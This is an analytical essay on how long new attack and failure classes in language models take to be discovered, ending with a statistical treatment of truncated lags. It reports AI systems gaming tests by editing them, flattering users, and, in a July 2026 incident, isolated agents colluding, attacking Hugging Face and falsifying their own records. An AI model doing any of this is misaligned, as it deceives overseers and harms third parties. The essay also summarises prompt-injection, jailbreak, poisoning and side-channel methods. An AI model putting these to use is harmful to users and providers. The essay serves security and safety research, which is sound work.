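On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta of its interface to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) described it as general-purpose and "text in, text out", meaning that a developer's program sent text and got back a continuation. To build a translation service, for example, a developer would write a fixed instruction, add the customer's sentence after it and send the two as one string.

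The announcement discussed misuse at some length. OpenAI reviewed each application before release, asked who its users would be, and named harassment, spam, disinformation and biased output as dangers. In each case, either a customer misuses the model or the model produces bad text by itself. The announcement did not mention a third party whose words end up in someone else's prompt, though OpenAI conceded that "we can't anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology".

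June 2020 is the earliest reasonable start date, but few people had access then, and the first GPT-3 models were better at continuing a pattern than at following instructions. In January 2022, OpenAI switched its default to models trained to follow instructions. Counting from then shortens the lag from 27 months to eight.

### From private report to public name

Preamble, an AI security company, made the first documented discovery of the weakness. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) shows that the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and got a confirmation within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May, but did not publish the exchange until 22 September, after others had described the attack. The company has an interest in claiming priority. *Exploring Prompt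 Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same order of events, but may rely on Preamble's account.

The earliest public text is probably *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, a paper by people from Preamble, submitted on 5 September. In the abstract, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) announce "a major security vulnerability" in the public release of GPT-3.

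Six days later, Riley Goodside posted a simple demonstration on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told the model to ignore the request and print a taunt. The model printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, and the model still followed the instruction in the sentence. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection and noted that people were already building software with prompts like Goodside's through OpenAI's paid API. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Goodside knew of Preamble's report.

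People proposed fixes at once, and others quickly broke them. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text inside quotation marks in a fixed data format. Brian Mastenbrook defeated this with text that imitated the end of the quotation and the start of a new task. Others wanted a second model to check for attacks, so Marco Buono wrote an input that also contained instructions for the checker. OpenAI had a model that took the instruction and the input in separate fields, but Willison reported that it was vulnerable too.

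On 15 September, Twitter users took over a recruitment company's bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, they could make it repeat or generate any phrase. This was the first working attack by the strict standard of a live product in public use, and it came four days after Goodside's. The next day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

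Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command and its data separately, so nothing a visitor types can become part of the command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models have no equivalent and that training can only make attacks less likely to succeed. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that anyone who cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

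### Instructions in retrieved pages

In the first demonstrations, the attacker typed directly into the product and could do little more than embarrass its owner. According to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, the attack was not a critical threat in 2022 because the models were not connected to other systems. This changed in February 2023, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that read web pages to answer questions.

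That month, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a piece of shared code, without ever interacting with the victim's application. When a user later asks an ordinary question, the application retrieves the text and adds it to the prompt, and the model follows the hidden instructions. A revised version of the paper, which also covers GPT-4, describes attacks on Bing Chat itself. Its sidebar could read the page a user had open, and instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user couldn't see them.

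Greshake and colleagues also listed what attackers might do next, including stealing data, spreading worms between mailboxes, and copying instructions into a model's memory so that they persist into later sessions. Other researchers have since demonstrated worms and memory attacks.

Security practitioners recognised prompt injection quickly. In August 2023, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, ranked it first in its original list for language-model applications. That was 11 months after the attack got its name. SQL injection, by contrast, still had no settled name two years after the *Phrack* article.

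Criminals seem to have been slower to use indirect prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Many of the hidden instructions they found were pranks or harmless requests, but others were meant to steal access keys for online services, delete files or make an agent send money through PayPal. Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Google's scan left out social media and could not have detected attacks sent by private email.

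### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers first tested defences with fixed collections of attack texts, and by mid-2025 the leading models resisted nearly all of them. That autumn, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker revise its text after each failure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that this broke twelve well-known defences and raised success rates from almost zero to over 90 per cent. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result for PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on one OpenAI model, but 28 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded.

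People can adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with 40,000 dollars in prizes. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, conceal it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

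A rate of 0.5 per cent is one success in every 200 attempts, and 200 attempts is not many for an automated attacker. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. But they could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker usually cannot do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have only one turn to work.

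By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from this competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models less than 1 per cent of the time. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health records. The user's task needs tools from only one field, and the attacker tries to make the agent call one particular tool from the other. Sixteen copies of a model, working in pairs, searched for a text that worked, sharing notes and their best results. Together they had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

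| Defending model | Scenarios resisted, 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted, full search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in every row. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Argon with weaker Gemini models instead, it withstood 150 attempts in at least 99 per cent of scenarios. Testers who had only those weaker attackers could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

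These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Google's separate filters were switched off, and the target actions were mostly harmless, so a model could not refuse them by recognising them as dangerous. In another test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had its outside defences on, and a different attacking model, limited to 25 attempts, succeeded in six of 80 scenarios. That test allowed far fewer attempts and used different scenarios, so it does not show how much the filters contributed.

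Defences that restrict the agent have held up better. *AutoDojo* compared ten defences and found that some still protected against adaptive attacks, especially those built into the surrounding system. David C recommends the simple rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not send money. The drawback of such restrictions is that the agent can do less of what people bought it to do.

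### Attacks with other enabling features

Some attacks on language models depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, rather than on mixing instructions with data. OpenAI released GPT-2's tokenizer in February 2019 and used essentially the same one for GPT-3. Its public vocabulary of 50,257 tokens includes strings, such as the usernames of a few prolific Reddit users, that almost never appeared in the models' training text, so the models never learned to handle them. In February 2023, four years after the vocabulary became public, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported dozens of these tokens. When asked to repeat one, the models might evade the question, insult the user or produce an unrelated word. This is a borderline attack class because erratic output is usually of little use to an attacker.

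Models can also memorise their training text, including private details. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted artificial secrets in the training data of small models and recovered them, and in December 2020 they extracted real data from GPT-2. They generated 600,000 samples, selected 1,800 that were suspiciously easy for the model to predict, and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text, some of which included names, telephone numbers and addresses. In November 2023 an overlapping group found that a repetitive request made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and print training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about 200 dollars.

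Once developers had trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, attackers could search automatically for text that prevented the refusal. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues added a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly changed individual tokens, using the model's parameters to estimate which changes would make it more likely to comply. They got Vicuna, a chatbot whose parameters were public, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose parameters were secret. The method extends work from 2019 on "universal adversarial triggers", sequences of tokens that cause a particular prediction whatever text accompanies them.

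Longer prompts made a simpler attack possible. OpenAI explained in its 2020 announcement that users could "program" GPT-3 by showing it a few examples. Early GPT-3 models could take in only about 2,000 tokens, too few for hundreds of example exchanges. Anthropic began offering prompts of 100,000 tokens in May 2023. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers filled a prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a real harmful question. A few exchanges had little effect, but the chance of a harmful answer rose steadily as they added more.

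Another attack recovers part of the model itself. Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal list of *d* numbers by a large matrix. Any collection of these sets of scores can vary in at most *d* independent directions, so an attacker who collects enough of them can find *d* by counting the directions. The same data reveals the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. In March 2024 Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the scores using the probabilities returned by OpenAI's interface and an option to make chosen tokens more likely. For under 20 dollars, they found that *d* was 1,024 and 2,048 in two of OpenAI's older models. A second group published a similar attack within days. People had been copying simpler models using the probabilities they returned since 2016.

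The last of these classes is a true side channel. Chatbots often send a reply token by token as they generate it. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each packet, which reveals the length of each token. In March 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a language model to guess the words from these lengths. They reconstructed 29 per cent of replies accurately and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. Some providers then padded their packets, but in November 2025 Microsoft researchers could still recognise conversations about a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing. Their accuracy was high for most of the 28 models they tested. In 2008, researchers had already used packet sizes to recognise phrases in encrypted internet calls.

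### Agents, memory and tool connections

Agents have added memory that lasts between sessions, which earlier chatbots lacked. An attacker can use one conversation to plant a false memory or hidden instruction that takes effect in a later one. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT in May 2024, about three months after OpenAI began testing the feature. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a later study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some looked harmless for nearly the whole task, so a filter that checked each prompt separately would miss them. Because the attacks were simulated, the study cannot show how common they are in practice.

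Tool connections have a similar weakness. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to use outside programs. Each program supplies a description of its tools, which goes into the prompt. Five months later, in April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported "tool poisoning", in which the description contains instructions that the model reads but the user normally does not see. The model may follow them even if it never calls the tool. A supplier can also change the description after the user has approved it.

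In July 2026 researchers in South Korea and the United States described agent data injection, in which an attacker falsifies a fact the agent relies on, such as the sender of a message or the identifier of a button, without giving the model any instructions (The Hacker News, *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026). In one test, a planted product review reused a real button's identifier, so an agent that meant to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now". In another, a comment on a software project appeared to come from its maintainer, and coding assistants would run the attacker's command if the developer approved it.

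Defences trained to recognise injected instructions mostly miss this attack because it contains none. It works because a model interprets punctuation loosely, so imitations of the marks around a trusted field can pass for the real ones. Mastenbrook had used the same weakness in September 2022 when he faked the end of a quotation. The researchers call their attack a new class, but its enabling feature is still the single stream of text, so by the definitions used here it is closer to a variant of prompt injection.

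*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to one flaw.

### The lags compared

The table's last column gives the time from the feature's arrival to the first public working attack. "Elsewhere" marks a hint about another kind of system. Such a hint would fail the stricter test, which requires a hint to connect the weakness to the feature in question.

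| Attack class | Enabling feature and start date | First public hint | Working attack | General recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | One text stream: GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | September 2022 | September 2022 | August 2023: OWASP list | 2 years 3 months |
| Indirect prompt injection | Retrieved pages: Bing Chat, February 2023 | February 2023 | Spring 2023 | August 2023: OWASP list | About 3 months at most |
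| Rare tokens | GPT-2 tokenizer, February 2019 | None known | February 2023 | No clear date | 4 years |
| Extraction of training data | Memorisation: GPT-2, February 2019 | 2018, in small models | December 2020 | No clear date | 1 year 10 months |
| Optimised adversarial text | Trained refusals: ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2019, in earlier models | July 2023 | About 2024: standard test sets | 8 months |
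| Many-example prompts | 100,000-token prompts, May 2023 | 2023, with few examples | April 2024 | No clear date | 11 months |
| Partial model theft | Output probabilities: GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | 2016, elsewhere | March 2024 | March 2024: providers restrict interfaces | 3 years 9 months |
| Packet sizes | Replies sent token by token: ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2008, elsewhere | March 2024 | From March 2024: some providers add padding | 1 year 3 months |
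| Memory poisoning | Lasting memory: ChatGPT, February 2024 | February 2023 | May 2024 | No clear date | 3 months |
| Tool poisoning | Model Context Protocol, November 2024 | None known | April 2025 | No clear date | 4 months |
| Agent data injection | Coding agents: Claude Code, February 2025 | September 2022 | July 2026 | Not yet | 1 year 4 months |

The median lag is about 15 months, and the longest is four years. Measured the same way, Rowhammer took almost five years, and Spectre and Meltdown took 22 years. But several of the shorter lags are for attacks that researchers adapted from other systems. Reading packet sizes was already a known attack on encrypted calls, so someone familiar with it only had to notice that chatbots sent their replies one token at a time. Prompt injection repeats a mistake that web developers had known about for two decades, yet OpenAI's customers still built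 their prompts by joining strings.

The start dates are at least as uncertain as those for hardware. Many-example prompts resemble Rowhammer because nobody could have demonstrated the attack on a model that accepted only short prompts. Indirect injection became a practical threat only when chatbots began to read other people's web pages. For agent data injection, counting from the launch of Claude's browser agent in August 2025 would shorten the lag from 16 months to about ten.

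The four classes whose features date from 2019 or 2020 took between 22 months and four years to discover. The seven with features from November 2022 or later took 16 months or less. ChatGPT brought many more researchers to the subject, and they already knew about prompt injection when developers added memory and tool connections, so the lags may really have become shorter. But part of the difference is unavoidable, because a feature introduced in late 2022 cannot yet have a lag much longer than four years.

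## Failures of AI systems that need no attacker

Every attack in that table needs an attacker, but language models also fail through ordinary training and use. The same method can date these failures if the first published prediction replaces the first hint, and the first experiment that produces the failure replaces the working attack. The first case outside an experiment is also worth recording, because a warning is useful only if it comes before then.

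### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking happens when the system finds a way to raise the score without doing the task.

Researchers predicted reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the intended task, long before language models did it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read 2016 paper, discussed the problem at length. Later that year, OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game that ignored the race and circled through the same targets to collect points.

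Reinforcement learning on coding tasks became a standard part of training language models around 2024, and the predicted behaviour followed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the typical publicly documented case of early 2026 as a single agent editing the tests its code has to pass, or getting into a file of answers it was not supposed to see. The first prediction came about eight years before 2024, so the lag is negative. This warning did not prevent the failure, because developers still need a score to train with even when they know that systems can game it.

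### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Training on human approval makes it possible, and OpenAI made models trained this way its default in January 2022. Researchers at Anthropic measured sycophancy in language models eleven months later, in December.

The best-known case in a product came more than two years later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

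OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but OpenAI had no test for it before release. The results of its other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was a poor safeguard, since a model that tells people what they want to hear should do well when they are asked whether they like it.

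OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release. But a sudden change in a product with hundreds of millions of users is one of the easiest failures to notice, so slower or subtler changes could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a small amount of training on one kind of bad behaviour could change a model's behaviour in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

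*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the two main controls. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as teaching material. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the model's deception of the user seems to matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced the effect. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect.

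"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" also describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This supports the idea that fine-tuning brings out a kind of character the model already learned from its pre-training text.

The start date is debatable. OpenAI first let customers fine-tune GPT-3 in 2021, about three and a half years before the discovery, but opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning only in August 2024, six months before it. The case for the later date is that the insecure code had much less effect on weaker models. But other narrow datasets do cause emergent misalignment in weaker models, so somebody might have found it earlier with different examples.

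The failure has since appeared where nobody was trying to cause it. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, describes a case in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview recorded in mid-2026. Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, and used them internally to measure dangerous abilities. According to Evans, the models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended.

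Reward hacking may be another route. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned.

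Repairs can also make the failure harder to find. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code with just 200 harmless examples. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that after repairs of this kind, or after mixing bad examples with many good ones, a model may still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad ones. His team trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous only if they contained fish. The model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Standard test questions would probably not reveal this behavior.

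### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a cheaper "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Its modern form dates from about 2015. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up traits that appear nowhere in the teacher's output.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered its output to leave only numbers, then trained a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on them. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same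 model. Evans suggests that loving owls slightly changes which numbers a model writes, so training an identical model to write those numbers also pushes it towards loving owls.

The lag from 2015 is about ten years, and limited capability can't explain it. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, so researchers could have demonstrated it as soon as distillation existed. As with Spectre, researchers had the means but hadn't thought to run the test.

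It is less clear how general this failure is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. In their tests on small open models, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 1 per cent under different ones. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these tests cannot show whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same cause.

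Google has seen something similar in its Gemini models, which have tended to deny that the year is 2026. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that Gemini 3 Flash picked up this habit from 10,000 answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date made almost no difference. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed the habit. The researchers count this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models did not start from the same parameters. Nobody seems to have confirmed a case of subliminal learning in a released model, but filtering training data can fail for other reasons.

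### Agents that acted together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on software set up for the purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

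Many of the agents that first looked for ways to trick the scoring program had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. The first message on the main channel came on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July the attack involved hundreds of agents. The investigators had to read the records with AI tools that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall scale.

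Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents were involved and that they wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put great effort into falsifying records of what they had done.

Because the attack grew out of attempts to fool a scorer, it could count as a variant of reward hacking, which researchers had predicted ten years earlier. But that prediction concerned a single system and its score. If cooperation between agents makes this a separate class, its enabling feature is running many agents side by side, a practice with no clear start date.

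### Which failures did people foresee?

The table's last column gives the time from the enabling feature to the first demonstration.

| Failure class | Enabling feature and start date | First prediction | First demonstration | First case outside an experiment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, about 2024 | 2016 | 2016, in a game | By 2025 | About minus 8 years |
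| Sycophancy | Training on human approval, January 2022 | 2022 or earlier | December 2022 | April 2025 at the latest | 11 months |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning by customers, 2021 (GPT-4o: August 2024) | None known | February 2025 | 2026, inside Anthropic | 6 months to 3½ years |
| Subliminal learning | Distillation, about 2015 | None known | July 2025 | None confirmed | About 10 years |
| Unauthorised cooperation | Many agents side by side, no clear date | 2016, if it is a form of reward hacking | July 2026 | July 2026 | Unknown |

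The best evidence that one of these failures surprised experts concerns emergent misalignment. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was highly unexpected. Evans calls it "a little survey" in which people tried to predict the outcome without knowing that anything about it was surprising. The survey was small, but asking people beforehand is much better than asking them afterwards whether they had expected the result. Evans also knows of no earlier theory that implied it.

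Other failures were predicted from theory. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* recalls that in 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI systems would learn to deceive people and avoid shutdown to protect their goals. Six years later, researchers were reporting such behaviour in large models.

These cases are too few to show whether predicted or unpredicted failures are more common. They are also a biased sample, because people remember predictions that came true and researchers like to publish surprising results. But the two kinds seem to have different causes. Reward hacking and sycophancy follow from what the training rewards, so people can predict them before a system exists. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning depend on how training in one area changes behaviour in another, which researchers have so far learned about mostly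 from experiments. Evans's team found one example by accident, when a model trained on about 200 outdated bird names began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

Prediction of this second kind has improved since then. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment was stronger on prompts that the original model represented as more similar to the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict failures before fine-tuning from examples of the training data and descriptions of the model and the failure. The score was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Leading models scored between 48 and 65 per cent when asked directly. A purpose-built system scored 80 per cent by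 combining an AI's reading of the data with how often the failure had appeared in other fine-tuning runs and in the model before fine-tuning. But the forecasters chose from a list of 16 known failures, so the test does not measure whether they could anticipate a new one.

### Failures that grow stronger gradually

Rowhammer became possible once memory cells were small enough, and researchers could date that threshold to within about a year. Language model failures often have no such threshold. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reported more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o, and even weaker models showed much less on the same data.

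How soon a gradual failure is discovered depends partly on how many answers somebody checks. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its answers, a tester needs about 3/*p* answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is 60 answers at a rate of 5 per cent and 3,000 at 0.1 per cent, so a small study would probably miss a failure as rare as the second.

People also disagree about how high the rate of misalignment must be to matter. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the cleanest tests on an open model had found misalignment in only 4 to 6 per cent of answers, which he did not consider notable. He also objected that the most striking results relied on hand-picked questions or on prompts made to resemble the training data. Evans calls a model that sabotages its users' research 5 per cent of the time completely unacceptable. Both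 positions are reasonable, because a small experimental effect may still be intolerable in a product.

Dating a gradual failure therefore requires a fixed test and a stated threshold. Chen and colleagues, for example, count a failure only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Researchers could then run the same test on older models to find when the failure first crossed the threshold, as Kim and colleagues did with old memory modules.

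Doing this for the July incident would require OpenAI's cooperation, because one of the models involved was internal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

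## What discovered lags say about undiscovered classes

The tables so far give lags only for attack and failure classes that somebody has found, so they leave out the undiscovered classes that the operator of a new system has to worry about. Epidemiologists have worked on a very similar problem since the 1980s, because early in an epidemic they see only the people who have already fallen ill or died.

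### Why lags look short in a young field

In a field that is five years old, nobody can observe a lag of more than five years. Statisticians call this right truncation. An attack class enters the sample only if someone discovers it before the count, so the sample has too many short lags.

Suppose that a new technology arrives with many hidden attack classes, and that researchers have the same constant chance of finding each one in any year. If the mean lag is *m* years, they find a share 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*) of the classes by year *t*, where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. With a mean of 20 years, that is 22 per cent by year five. The average lag of the classes found by then is

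*m* − *t* × exp(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − exp(−*t*/*m*)),

which comes to 2.4 years. Anyone who looked only at the discovered classes would think researchers in this field were eight times faster than they are.

| True mean lag | Share found by year five | Average lag of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92% | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 63% | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 20 years | 22% | 2.4 years |
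| 100 years | 5% | 2.5 years |

The last column hardly changes once the true mean exceeds five years. Distinguishing a true mean of 10 years from one of 20 with reasonable confidence would take about 800 discovered classes, and the tables so far contain only a few dozen.

These figures assume that all the features appear at the start. If they arrive steadily over the five years, researchers have had less time to find flaws in the later ones. If the true mean lag is 20 years, they would then have found only 12 per cent of the classes, after an average lag of 1.6 years. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains that the bias is largest while an epidemic is growing, because many recent cases have long delays that nobody has observed yet. A field that adds more features every year has the same problem.

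Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review ways to correct for this. One method divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability that a delay would be short enough to enter the sample, then finds the distribution that best fits the data. In their example of 304 people in the UK who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, the average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. With one common type of curve, the corrected estimates ranged from 19 to 36 days, depending partly on how fast they assumed the epidemic was growing. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* applies a similar correction to reports of drug side effects.

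The corrected estimates vary so much because the sample shows how common a one-year lag is compared with a four-year lag, but not what share of all lags is longer than five years. That share has to come from the assumed shape of the curve, and a curve can fit the first five years perfectly and still be badly wrong about the rest. If half of all classes take about a year to find and the other half take forty, a five-year sample will contain almost none of the forty-year classes. But if every lag is under two years, the sample soon becomes nearly complete and its average is about right. Seaman and colleagues accept that long delays are probably rare if many early cases could have shown them and none did, but they warn that a separate group with much longer delays may still exist.

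Early research on AIDS shows how much such estimates can change. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues found a simple average of 2.6 years from infection to diagnosis among people infected through blood transfusions, which they recognised as too low (*A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, 1986). Medley, Anderson and Cox estimated 8.2 years for adults infected the same way, and cited recent estimates by others of 4.5 and 15 years (*Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, 1987). Researchers who later followed a group of infected people over time estimated nearly ten years.

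### What a quiet period shows

Even a system with no known attack provides some evidence. Let *p* be the probability, judged at release, that the design contains a particular attack class. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that such a class, if it exists, is still undiscovered after *t* years. After *t* quiet years, the probability that the class exists is

*pS*(*t*) / (*pS*(*t*) + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5 and the mean lag is 10 years, *S*(2) is 0.82, so two years without a discovery lower the probability only from 0.5 to 0.45. Ten such years lower it to 0.27, and it takes about 29 to reach 0.05.

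The result depends mostly on the assumed lag. With a mean of two years instead of ten, two quiet years would lower the probability to 0.27. Truncation can therefore mislead an operator about the lag and, as a result, about the probability. If the true mean is 20 years but the operator uses the average of 2.4 years observed in a young field, the operator will put the probability at 0.30 after two quiet years, when it should be 0.48.

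A new design may also contain several undiscovered classes. If the expected number is three, and they occur independently, the chance that the design contains at least one is 95 per cent at release. If the mean lag is 10 years, that chance is still 91 per cent after two years with no discoveries.

Engineers use the same reasoning to assess safety-critical software. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) starts with the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, then makes the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty program fails. In its example, a car maker gives a safety system a 50 per cent chance of being free of faults, and its cars run for a year without a failure. The chance that a fleet of the same size will run for another year without a failure is then more than 80 per cent, even in the worst case.

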